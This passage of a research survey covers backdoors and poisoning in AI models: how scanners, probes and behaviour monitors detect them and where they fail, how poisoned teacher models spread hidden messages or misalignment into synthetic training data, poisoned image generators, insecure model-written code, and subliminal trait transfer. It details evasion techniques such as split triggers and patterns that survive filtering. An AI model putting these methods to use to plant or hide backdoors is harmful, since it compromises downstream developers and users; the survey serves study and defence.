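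The team compared the scanner with two earlier detectors on four of those families. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek distillation of Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
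| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

(BAIT's percentages correspond to fractions of seven and 13 models, not six and 12, so the comparison may not be exact.)

The first three steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method need no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The researchers describe the whole method this way, but the fourth step used one test for repeated text and another for insecure code. An agent that quietly sends a customer's address to a stranger might pass both. The researchers say others could add tests for more behaviours, but users would have to guess which ones to add.

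The method also assumes that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning and has a fixed trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the method works best when the response is fixed too, and that it can't examine a model available only through a paid online service. The method has not been shown to work on Hu and colleagues' backdoors, and there is reason to doubt that it would, because a marker from a chat format may bring back examples learned as conversations, but Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose.

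A trigger based on a topic is also hard to recover this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise. Of 512 outputs sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. This experiment tested the scanner's premise with simpler sampling, not the full scanner.

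Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the investigator already knows the bad action and looks for what triggers it. They searched for meaningful triggers, such as a certain year, rather than arbitrary strings. Their methods worked on simple backdoors built for testing but failed in more realistic settings.

Attackers can also split the trigger into parts. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message. The model's training data includes examples with just one of the phrases and a normal response, so a search that finds only half the trigger turns up nothing unusual. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that similar training could stop near-matches to a trigger from activating the backdoor, which would remove one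 of their scanner's advantages.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A trigger changes the numbers inside a model, called *activations*, before it changes the output. A simple classifier, called a *probe*, can be trained on these activations to tell normal from suspicious activity.

Probes have been very good at distinguishing triggered inputs from normal ones in models that researchers backdoored themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites 2024 results from Anthropic with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that the probe scored a random triggered input higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. The researchers trained some of these probes on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

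According to the same analysis, the result may not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade the probe. A probe also can detect a backdoor only when the input contains the trigger. It can raise an alarm when a deployed model is about to misbehave, but running it on 10,000 harmless inputs won't reveal a backdoor that none of them activates.

Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, studied the mechanism in more detail in models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Using *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into separate features, they found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Suppressing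 certain other features stopped the language switch. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, so the work is more useful for understanding a backdoor than for finding one in an unfamiliar download.

An investigator with a trusted copy of the base model can also compare its weights with the suspect model's. An adapter already stores the difference in a separate file. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage check for backdoored adapters before deployment. The main difficulty is telling harmful changes from useful ones. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, Watch the Weights flagged nearly every harmless task.

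### Watching what an agent does

Other detectors ignore the weights and look for odd behaviour, such as an agent reading far more files than its task requires. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) tested whether a company that runs several models could train one such detector and use it on all of them.

The study used 1,198 traces from agents built on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Half the traces contained an attack. The detectors examined 51 features of each trace, such as the time between steps, the order of tool calls and the amount of data going in and out. They classified 92.7% of traces correctly when the traces came from the same model as their training data, but 49.2% when the traces came from other models, which is no better than random guessing.

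Timing was the main cause, because the models worked at very different speeds. The order of tool calls varied less. When Sanna trained a detector on traces from all six models and included the model that produced each trace as an input, accuracy rose to 90.6%. A company would therefore need examples of attacks on every model it uses, and new examples whenever it switches models.

None of the six models had a backdoor in its weights. Sanna simulated attacks by adding malicious examples to an agent's instructions or by replacing its tools with versions that copied data. The result is good evidence that behaviour monitors don't transfer automatically, but we can infer little from it about weight scanners. Microsoft's scanner worked on several model families without retraining, though only on the backdoors it was tested on.

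Behavioural tests before deployment are most useful when they resemble the buyer's own work. Random phrases would almost never contain a trigger made of rare characters. But if the attacker had used a company's name in the trigger, that company would have had about a 50% chance of seeing the command in each answer when it tested Hu and colleagues' largest model with its own file paths. Sensible tests would also include the names of the buyer's products and major customers, future dates, and the real system prompt. The buyer should repeat the tests after fine-tuning and run them in the agent framework it plans to use, since one of the *Kerkoporta* backdoors worked only when a certain tool was available in Claude Code.

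### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the bicycle firm thinks one in 100 models like the one it wants has a backdoor. If Microsoft's scanner catches 36 of every 41 backdoored models and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers the chance that the firm's model has a backdoor to about one in 800. This assumes that any backdoor would resemble those in Microsoft's tests. If only half would, and the scanner missed all the rest, the chance would fall only to about one in 180. The firm has no reliable way to estimate either the starting figure or the share of backdoors the scanner can find.

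If the firm tests the model on 1,000 typical customer messages and sees nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 0.3% of such messages. This is a useful limit on accidental faults, but it doesn't limit how often an attacker can make the model misbehave, because the attacker can send the trigger at any time.

If the checksum matches, the chat template is official, the scan is clean and the test results are good, the firm can reasonably believe that it has the file the developer published, that the model works on ordinary requests, and that a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger and response is unlikely. These checks don't rule out a backdoor.

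Hu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what a deployed agent can do, for example by running it in a sandbox and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These controls work even if nobody knows the trigger. If the order-lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's order, and the agent has no other tools, even a backdoored model can't send that customer's address to a stranger.

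## Synthetic data from a poisoned generator

A developer may download a model only to write training data for another model, and never deploy it. Restricting the tools this teacher model can use doesn't help, because the text it writes can harm the student that trains on it. In the attack through the order-lookup tool, an intruder misled a clean teacher. A teacher can also have poisoned weights when the developer downloads it, and how much of the poison reaches the student depends largely on the prompts the developer gives the teacher.

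### How a teacher writes a training set

Suppose the bicycle firm wants its agent to answer general questions as well as look up orders. It could build a training set in four steps:

1. The firm chooses the queries. It can take them from public datasets, collect them from real users or pay people to write them.
2. The teacher answers each query. The software builds the answer one token at a time and picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the teacher assigns, so the same query can produce different answers.
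3. The firm filters the results, for instance by deleting duplicates and answers that fail an automatic check.
4. It trains the student on the queries and answers that remain.

An attacker who has poisoned the teacher but has no access to the firm can influence only the second step. The firm chooses the queries, and most of them may have nothing to do with the attacker's subject.

The infection rate therefore depends on three numbers. Let q be the share of queries that touch the poisoned subject or contain the trigger. Let a be the share of those queries for which the teacher writes the attacker's content, and b the same share for all other queries. Before filtering,

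infection rate = qa + (1 − q)b

### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured how much poisoned content passes from one language model to the next. They poisoned teacher models with several existing attacks, had them answer ordinary queries, and found almost none of the attackers' content in the answers.

To find out why, they searched 4.3 million queries from three public training sets for the subjects the attacks had targeted. In four comparisons, the share of relevant queries was 0.09%, 0.23%, 0.24% and 0.00%, so q in the formula is tiny. An ordinary attack also keeps b close to zero, because the attacker wants the model to behave normally on everything else.

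If the bicycle firm uses 100,000 queries and 0.09% of them touch the poisoned subject, a teacher that misbehaves on all 90 of those (a = 1, b = 0) produces 90 bad examples. Poisoning the teacher more heavily wouldn't produce any more, because a can't exceed 1. Liang and colleagues make the same point about an attacker who poisons as much as 40% of the teacher's training data. If a backdoor's trigger is a random string, q is practically zero, and so is the number of bad examples.

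This protects the firm only if 90 examples are too few to matter. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 to plant their German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, even in a dataset of 100,000. A different behaviour might need more, but the infection rate alone doesn't show whether 90 would be enough. The student model would also see no clean examples on that subject to counteract the bad ones.

Liang and colleagues trained on much smaller sets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, and the infection rates they report are consistent with generated sets of the same sizes. At 0.09%, 5,000 answers would include four or five bad ones. Ordinary attacks faded in their student models, but with so few bad answers, this is weak evidence about a developer who generates 100,000 answers or a million.

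The value of q also depends on what the firm is training its model to do. A firm that trains a general assistant will very rarely ask the generator about any one company or politician. But if the bicycle firm trains a customer-service agent and an attacker has poisoned the subject of refunds, perhaps a tenth of the firm's queries will involve refunds.

Liang and colleagues write that infection from ordinary attacks stayed below 0.1%, but nine of the 21 results in their tables are higher. Eight are between 0.12% and 0.45%, and the ninth is 1.10%, or about 55 answers in 5,000. The ninth came from an attack that taught the teacher a false value for the mathematical constant e through short standalone statements instead of questions and answers. Hardly any queries in the maths dataset concerned that constant, so the teacher was probably bringing the false value into answers about other things,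 meaning that b was small but not zero.

The attack meant to make the teacher recommend a particular company worked in only 5.26% of tests on the teacher itself, so its low infection rate of 0.06% shows little about whether poison spreads. The false value of e is a better test. After learning it through questions and answers, the teacher gave it every time someone asked, but only 0.22% of the generated answers contained it.

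### Attaching the poison to ordinary answers

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that raises b. When they trained the teacher, they hid the attacker's message in normal answers, such as a travel itinerary or a film script, to unrelated questions. The teacher learned to insert the message whatever the topic, so the firm's choice of queries no longer protected the student.

They refined the method in two ways. First, they searched the training data for common short phrases that can continue in many different ways, so a message inserted after one competes with no single likely next word. Second, they had a language model write a sentence on each side of the message, linking it to the surrounding text. In some tests they also chose answers on related themes, where the message would look less out of place.

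The teacher was Meta's Llama-3 8B, and 2% of its fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The poisoned model then answered different queries from the same datasets. The table gives the infection rates.

| Where the message went in the teacher's training data | Hostile claim about a politician | False value of e | Praise for one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| In separate questions and answers | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
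| At the start of ordinary answers | 1.30% | 0.16% | 0.36% |
| At the end of ordinary answers | 77.96% | 0.22% | 73.38% |
| At a random point | 65.14% | 40.38% | 66.74% |
| After a chosen three-token phrase | 72.44% | 28.68% | 66.14% |
| After a chosen four-token phrase | 85.64% | 62.38% | 87.82% |
| After a chosen three-token phrase in a related answer, with linking sentences | 22.98% | 14.48% | 58.00% |

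Most of the effect came from simply putting the message inside ordinary answers. Placing it at random worked about as well as searching for three-token phrases, so an attacker could get most of the benefit without the search.

The size of the jump is hard to explain. A model that reproduced its training data faithfully would put the message in about 2% of its answers, the same share as in training. The paper's mathematical analysis also treats a fully trained model as repeating content about as often as it appeared in training, which doesn't account for rates of 60% or 80%. The experiment is worth repeating by another team before anyone relies on the exact figures.

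An infected answer is also not necessarily harmful. Liang and colleagues counted any answer containing the message as infected, but some of their printed samples immediately contradict the message. One answer from the teacher contains the false value of e, followed by a note that the number is actually pi.

The team ran similar tests with five established backdoor attacks. In these tests, the attached message was a whole poisoned exchange, including its trigger, rewritten as plain text. Infection rose from at most 0.45% to between 22% and 67%. These answers train the student on descriptions of the backdoor instead of examples of it. That may be enough to plant one, since Hu and colleagues found that ordinary prose linking a trigger to a command worked better than sample conversations. However, they tested this in pretraining.

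Spreading the poison weakened its effect on the teacher. The share of triggered requests that the teacher refused fell from 100% to 58.29% with one standard attack and from 99.5% to 27.5% with another. But the success rate of backdoors that unlock harmful answers hardly changed. It was between 84% and 90% for all five original attacks, as would also be expected if the model answered most harmful requests with or without the trigger.

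An attacker can avoid most of this loss by writing half the poisoned examples in the old form and half in the new. With this mix, success rates for the refusal backdoor were between 69.5% and 100% in the teacher, with infection rates between 35% and 79%. But Liang and colleagues caution that a high success rate in the teacher doesn't guarantee one in the student.

To test whether poisoning passes to student models, researchers trained a chain of five models, each on the previous one's answers. The success rate of ordinary poisoning dropped sharply after the first model. When the attacker's message was attached to ordinary answers, the rate held steady and in places rose. A developer who trains each new model on the last one's output could therefore pass the poison from one generation to the next without further action by the attacker.

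The attack leaves a detectable trace because a sentence about a politician is improbable in the middle of a safari itinerary. The team built a detector that slides a short window along each training example and flags sudden jumps in perplexity. With a three-token window, it caught 87.2% of the messages inserted at random, but only 45.6% of those placed after a chosen phrase and 29.2% when linking sentences surrounded them. It also flagged 13.6% of clean examples. If a teacher's training set of 5,000 examples included 100 poisoned ones with linking sentences, the detector would catch about 29 of them and wrongly flag about 670 clean examples.

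The attack would be easier to catch in the student's training data. Even at the lowest infection rate with linking sentences, 14.48%, someone who read 20 random answers would have about a 96% chance of seeing the message at least once. A program that counts repeated sentences would also find it, because each message in the data-poisoning tests had only three wordings. An attacker could vary the wording more or aim for a lower infection rate, but the experiments didn't test how well either would work.

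### Copying probabilities instead of text

Some developers train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, as well as on the text it writes. This method, a form of *distillation*, gives the student much more information. If a teacher would refuse a request 5% of the time, a single sampled answer will probably contain no refusal, but the full probabilities show the tendency every time.

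*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods with a teacher that has a backdoor for refusing requests. The backdoor passed weakly or not at all to students that trained on the teacher's text, but substantially to students that trained on its probabilities. The explanation fits Liang and colleagues' result. If the teacher's sampled answers don't show the behaviour, the student has little evidence to learn it from. (Teachers can pass on some traits through text that looks unrelated to them, so clean-looking answers don't guarantee a clean student either.)

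According to *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), existing backdoors in language models don't transfer reliably from teacher to student, even when the student learns from the teacher's output probabilities. But the researchers argue that earlier work underestimated the risk by using triggers made of rare tokens. A rare token hardly ever appears in distillation text, so the student rarely sees how the teacher responds to it. The researchers also built a backdoor that does survive distillation.

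Developers can most easily use a generator's full output probabilities when they have downloaded the model, but a stranger could have altered a downloaded model. Training only on sampled text would reduce quality somewhat but partly protect against triggered behaviour.

A student model may learn a backdoor even from a clean teacher if an attacker can choose the queries. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an attack on image classifiers that poisoned only the pictures used for distillation, not the teacher. The students still learned the backdoor, with high attack success rates and little loss of accuracy on clean pictures. A public set of queries therefore needs the same care as a set of finished training examples.

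### Poisoned picture generators

A developer who trains a classifier to distinguish ten kinds of object needs pictures of all ten. If an attacker poisons the generator's pictures of one kind, the developer must still request them, so q is 10% instead of 0.09%.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, exploited this with *diffusion models*, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step, guided by a caption. The attack works like this:

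1. The attacker adds a faint pattern to training pictures of one class, such as golf balls, and trains a diffusion model on them. The captions stay correct.
2. A developer downloads the model and asks for pictures of each class by name. The golf balls look like golf balls, but they carry the pattern.
3. The developer mixes these pictures with an equal number of real ones and trains a classifier, which learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a golf ball.
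4. The attacker later adds the pattern to a picture of something else, and the classifier labels it a golf ball.

With ten equal classes, up to 10% of the generated pictures carry the pattern, which is up to 5% of the whole training set. A person checking the labels would find no mistakes.

Lu and colleagues first trained diffusion models from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with the pattern in all or half of the target class's pictures. For comparison, they put the same patterns directly into a classifier's real training pictures at the same rates. They used four established patterns and one of their own, U-COMBAT. The table gives attack success rates.

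| Pattern | All target pictures marked: direct | All marked: through the generator | Half marked: direct | Half marked: through the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.80% | 99.61% | 91.43% | 76.30% |
| LC | 67.27% | 72.19% | 36.18% | 14.13% |
| Narcissus | 98.79% | 63.29% | 97.88% | 58.61% |
| COMBAT | 97.72% | 75.03% | 93.28% | 63.51% |
| U-COMBAT | 97.72% | 79.80% | 93.28% | 65.22% |

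The attack is comparable to conventional backdoors, as the abstract says, when it uses SIG, a simple wave pattern, but less so with finely detailed patterns, because the generator blurs small details when it redraws them. A generator trained on both marked and unmarked pictures also reproduces the pattern less consistently, so marking only half the pictures weakened the attack more here than in direct poisoning.

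The poisoned pictures still improved the classifier's accuracy. It was 93.8% accurate when trained on real pictures alone. Adding pictures from a clean generator raised this to 94.53%, and adding pictures from the fully poisoned generators raised it to between 94.15% and 94.39%. A developer who compared accuracy with and without the synthetic pictures would keep them.

Few attackers would train a large picture generator from scratch, so the team also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used open model. Ordinary fine-tuning on pictures with the COMBAT pattern gave an attack success rate of only 2.5%, and the generated pictures were poor. Stable Diffusion loses fine detail when it compresses pictures before processing them, and its denoising removes faint patterns along with the noise.

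Lu and colleagues addressed this by designing a pattern that survives blurring and adding terms to the training objective that keep marked and unmarked pictures apart. The success rate rose to 46.5%, and the simpler SIG pattern reached 63.7%. Fine-tuning took about an hour. In these tests, however, they gave the classifier a stronger pattern than the one in the generator's training pictures, two and a half times as strong for U-COMBAT. The figures may therefore overstate how well a pattern of the original strength would work.

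Developers with few real pictures depend most on generated ones. In one test, researchers trained a classifier on five real pictures and 800 generated ones per class. The generated pictures raised its accuracy by more than ten percentage points but also planted the backdoor in it. In another test, which used only generated pictures, the attack succeeded up to 64.5% of the time.

Two well-known defences failed on the finished classifiers. Fine-Pruning removes the parts of a network that are least active on clean pictures, hoping to remove the backdoor with them, but no amount of pruning removed the backdoor while keeping the accuracy. Neural Cleanse finds, for each class, the smallest change that would make the classifier put any picture in that class, and flags the classifier if one class needs an unusually small change. It didn't flag the classifiers with either pattern tested.

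A second image study, *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025), tested a ControlNet backdoor that activates only when a trigger is present. ControlNet is an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow a guide image, such as an outline of the edges in a photograph. Hugging Face hosts more than 1,100 versions of it.

Researchers fine-tuned ControlNets for two versions of Stable Diffusion on 1,000 pictures each. For the poisoned examples, they stamped a small logo in the corner of a photograph, recomputed its outline, and paired the outline with an explicit image instead of the original photograph. The trained model was supposed to produce that image whenever the logo appeared in the outline, regardless of the text prompt. A test counted as a success only if a detector rated the output as explicit and the output closely resembled the intended image.

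| Pictures | Model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | Stable Diffusion v2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | Stable Diffusion v2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

Ten poisoned pictures in 1,000 were enough in most cases. The drop from 98% to 74% with more poisoned pictures suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. Lapid and Dubin stopped training once the attack worked on each of 50 validation pictures, which an attacker can do only by controlling the training run.

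Lapid and Dubin measured what the generator produced but did not train another model on its pictures. A developer who used this ControlNet to make training data would probably get clean pictures, because ordinary outlines don't contain the logo, just as ordinary prompts don't contain rare text triggers. The generator would produce poisoned pictures if the attacker also supplied the outlines. A content filter could easily catch an explicit image in place of a bicycle, but not a faint pattern on a correctly labelled golf ball.

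### Insecure code that nobody planted

Model-written training data can also make a student less safe when no attacker is involved. Language models often write code with security holes, and a student trained on this code may learn to make the same mistakes. These flaws appear in the student's ordinary work without a trigger, unlike backdoors, so a developer can find many of them by running a security scanner on the programs it writes.

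The clearest measurement comes from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025). The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write about 10,000 Python exercises, each with an insecure program and a corrected version. CodeQL and Bandit, two programs that search code for known kinds of flaw, found security problems in 37.4% of the corrected versions. Some still had the original flaw, and others had a different one.

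The team sent the tools' reports back to GPT-4o and asked it to repair the code. One round cut the share of flawed programs to 12.7%, and three rounds cut it to 9.4%. To measure the effect on a student model, the team trained StarCoder2, an open coding model with seven billion parameters, on different versions of the data.

| Training data | Flawed "secure" examples | Student's programs with a flaw | Ordinary coding tasks solved |
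|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| No repair | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One round of repair | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One round, remaining flawed examples deleted | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three rounds of repair | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

The student trained on unrepaired data wrote insecure programs almost three times as often as the one trained on data with one round of repair, which is good evidence that flaws in synthetic data affect the student. But the flaws don't simply carry over. Even the unrepaired data made StarCoder2 safer than it had been, and deleting the last 1,270 or so flawed examples made no real difference. The test may not have covered the kinds of flaws that remained. Repair also rewrites a program, so the student may have benefited from other changes to the code.

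The training method mattered as much as the repair. The students in the table learned to prefer each secure program over its insecure partner, with extra weight on the few tokens where the two differed. When StarCoder2 instead learned only to imitate the secure programs after one round of repair, 31.6% of the programs it wrote had a flaw, about the same as with preference training on unrepaired data. Developers who train on model-written code usually have no insecure partner for each example, so their results may be closer to the 31.6%.

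The same tools, CodeQL and Bandit, guided the repairs and scored the students, so a student could have learned to avoid what these tools detect while still making mistakes they miss. The percentages are also based on warnings rather than working attacks, and the tools flag some code that no attacker could exploit in practice.

Training a model on vulnerable code doesn't always make it write vulnerable code. In an experiment described in *Poison with Style* (2026), researchers used CodeQL to scan six million files from The Stack, a large public collection of mostly human-written programs, and trained a model to fill in the vulnerable functions they found. The model then wrote vulnerable code in 38.2% of tests for poor input checking, but in only 2.3% of tests for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. The researchers attribute the weak results to the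 small number of usable examples and the model's existing safety training. They concluded that ordinary vulnerable code is an inefficient way to poison a model.

Synthetic code can even improve security if developers design it for that purpose. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) describes a pipeline that generates training examples from published descriptions of known weaknesses, and models trained on these examples wrote more secure code. Most synthetic datasets have no such aim, and newer teacher models still write insecure code. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), every model tested wrote some code with security weaknesses. JavaScript and Java programs had more weaknesses than Python and Go programs, and attempts to fix a program sometimes introduced new ones.

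A filter that checks only whether code works may leave all of this in place. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe a filter as a reweighting of the teacher's output. If the teacher writes program c with probability p(c), and the filter accepts it with probability r(c), then its share of the accepted data is

p(c)r(c) / Z

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 generated programs have a security hole, and 80% of programs pass their tests whether they have a hole or not. The developer keeps 800 programs, of which 240 have a hole. That is still 30%. To lower it, the filter has to accept insecure programs less often than secure ones, and tests of whether a program does its job rarely do that.

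Errors may also build up when a model's code is used to train its successor. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists such feedback loops as one of three broad risks of AI-written code. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports that errors accumulated when researchers retrained a model over ten generations, each time on the previous generation's output.

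Song and colleagues tested the loop on coding models, mainly SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote a pool of programs, and the team trained it on 5,000 they picked from that pool. They compared no review, fixed outside checks such as whether the code compiles, and review by the model itself. The models ended up worse than they started under every policy, though the outside checks kept more of the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. The tests measured whether programs gave correct results, so they don't show whether security holes multiply at the same rate.

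Self-review sometimes looked good in the early rounds and then stopped working. As the model got worse, so did its judgement, until it accepted nearly everything it wrote. In the formula, r(c) had become almost the same for every program, which is equivalent to having no filter. This was clearest in a version where the model only marked each program as acceptable or not. Its approval scores rose while its programs solved fewer benchmark tasks.

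## Traits that pass through data that looks unrelated

Insecure code and planted messages are visible in the training data, so a good enough filter could find them. But a student model can also pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. If a model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and another copy of the same model trains on them, the second copy starts naming the owl as its favourite animal. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. Cloud, Le and colleagues first posted the finding in July 2025, and Nature published it in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

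### The owl experiments

The standard experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers give the teacher a trait, usually through a system prompt saying that it loves owls. Fine-tuning the teacher also works.
2. The teacher continues short lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter deletes every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.
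5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

According to Gisler, He and Qiu's *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models in the original work chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline after training on lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls. Training on numbers might itself change a model's answers, so researchers usually train a second student on lists from a teacher without the trait and compare the two.

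Cloud and colleagues got similar results with code and step-by-step maths reasoning. They also looked for the trait by asking other models to judge the data and by putting examples from it in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither method found the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026).

The trait mostly failed to pass between models from different families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Even then, it can be inconsistent. Nief, Fu and colleagues note in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the original team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but that only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix) transferred in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

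### When the trait is harmful

Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher to be *misaligned*, meaning that it gave harmful answers to a wide range of questions. Training a student on this teacher's number lists made the student misaligned too, even though the team had first removed numbers with negative associations.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) measured this with data closer to what developers use. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B to give bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sport. These teacher models then answered 1,200 harmless requests on a wide range of topics, and another model deleted any answers that looked harmful or incoherent. In a second version, the teachers answered 7,500 maths problems.

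The team trained students to imitate a teacher's text, match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, or write their own answers while the teacher scored each token. The table shows how often the students gave harmful but coherent answers to questions about medicine and sport. The teachers did so 83.3% of the time, and the original model did so 6.7% of the time.

| How the student learned | Harmless requests | Maths problems |
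|---|---|---|
| Imitated the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matched the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Wrote its own answers, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The maths results are lower, but they are better evidence of subliminal learning, because a maths solution has little room for the slightly bad advice that a filter can miss in a reply to an everyday request. However, the baseline is the original model rather than a student that learned maths from a healthy teacher, and fine-tuning alone can weaken a model's safety training. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because healthy teachers using the same three methods brought misaligned students back close to the original rate.

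The third method uses none of the teacher's text as training data, so a developer who uses it has to judge the teacher itself. Askin and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3-14B, to test filtering the student's own answers before each update. The filter removed 15% to 20% of the answers, but the student became just as misaligned.

### The theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why it helps for the two models to start identical. Suppose both start from the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, a list with one number for each weight. For any input, let J be a table of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ.

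The student's first training step tries to close this gap. With learning rate η, gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights by

η JᵀJΔ

To find out whether this step goes the same way as the teacher's change, multiply it by Δ, entry by entry, and add up the results:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's direction, whatever the input. If the teacher's change came from a training step that made the teacher more likely to choose owls, the student's step also makes the student more likely to do so, or has no effect.

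For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its output on number lists is the first weight minus the second. The teacher's training raises the first weight by 3 and the second by 1, so its output rises by 2. To match that, the student raises its first weight by 1 and lowers its second by 1. The second change is in the wrong direction, but the teacher's first weight changed more than its second, so the student still ends up closer to the teacher.

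If the models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs mostly reflects differences that existed before the teacher learned anything. The two models also respond differently to changes in their weights, so the calculation no longer contains the square and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem has strict assumptions. The teacher's change must be small (the proof uses a single training step), the student must also take one small step, and the student must learn from the teacher's outputs directly, not from a few sampled words. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result, which holds near the shared starting point but doesn't guarantee that later steps keep moving the student toward the teacher. The theorem also gives only the direction of the student's change, not its size, so the student might learn too little of the trait for anyone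 to notice.

### Testing the theorem over many steps

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after the first training step, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, so it never trains on a digit or a label.

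Over 100 runs, the students recognised an average of 55.3% of digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. About 78% of training steps pointed at least slightly towards better digit recognition, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

The researchers then removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student copied the spare outputs just as well as before. This is strong evidence that many small pushes in the same direction cause the effect, at least in this network. A developer couldn't use the method as a defence because it requires knowing which trait to remove.

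The team also tested *liminal training*, an existing defence that keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training and then gradually relaxes this restriction. It had worked on small language models, but here it only reduced accuracy to 49%. The student learned the skill more slowly at first and caught up once the restriction loosened.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extended the mathematics to explain two other features of the digit experiment. More spare outputs transfer more of the skill because each gives the student another measurement of how the teacher has changed. Random noise works better than real pictures because it activates more of the network. Their strict guarantee also covers only a single training step, but they argue that part of it survives over more steps.

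### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Few companies train on lists of numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it write multiple paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a word filter removed any reference to the animal. They then trained student models on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

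They chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher that had no favourite animal, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The gains for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the gain for owls could have been due to chance.

The teachers then paraphrased sentences that insulted the animal they were supposed to love, including one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". Training on these paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points and for eagles by 12.8. Insulting sentences paraphrased by the neutral teacher had no clear effect, so the amount of text about dolphins was not the cause.

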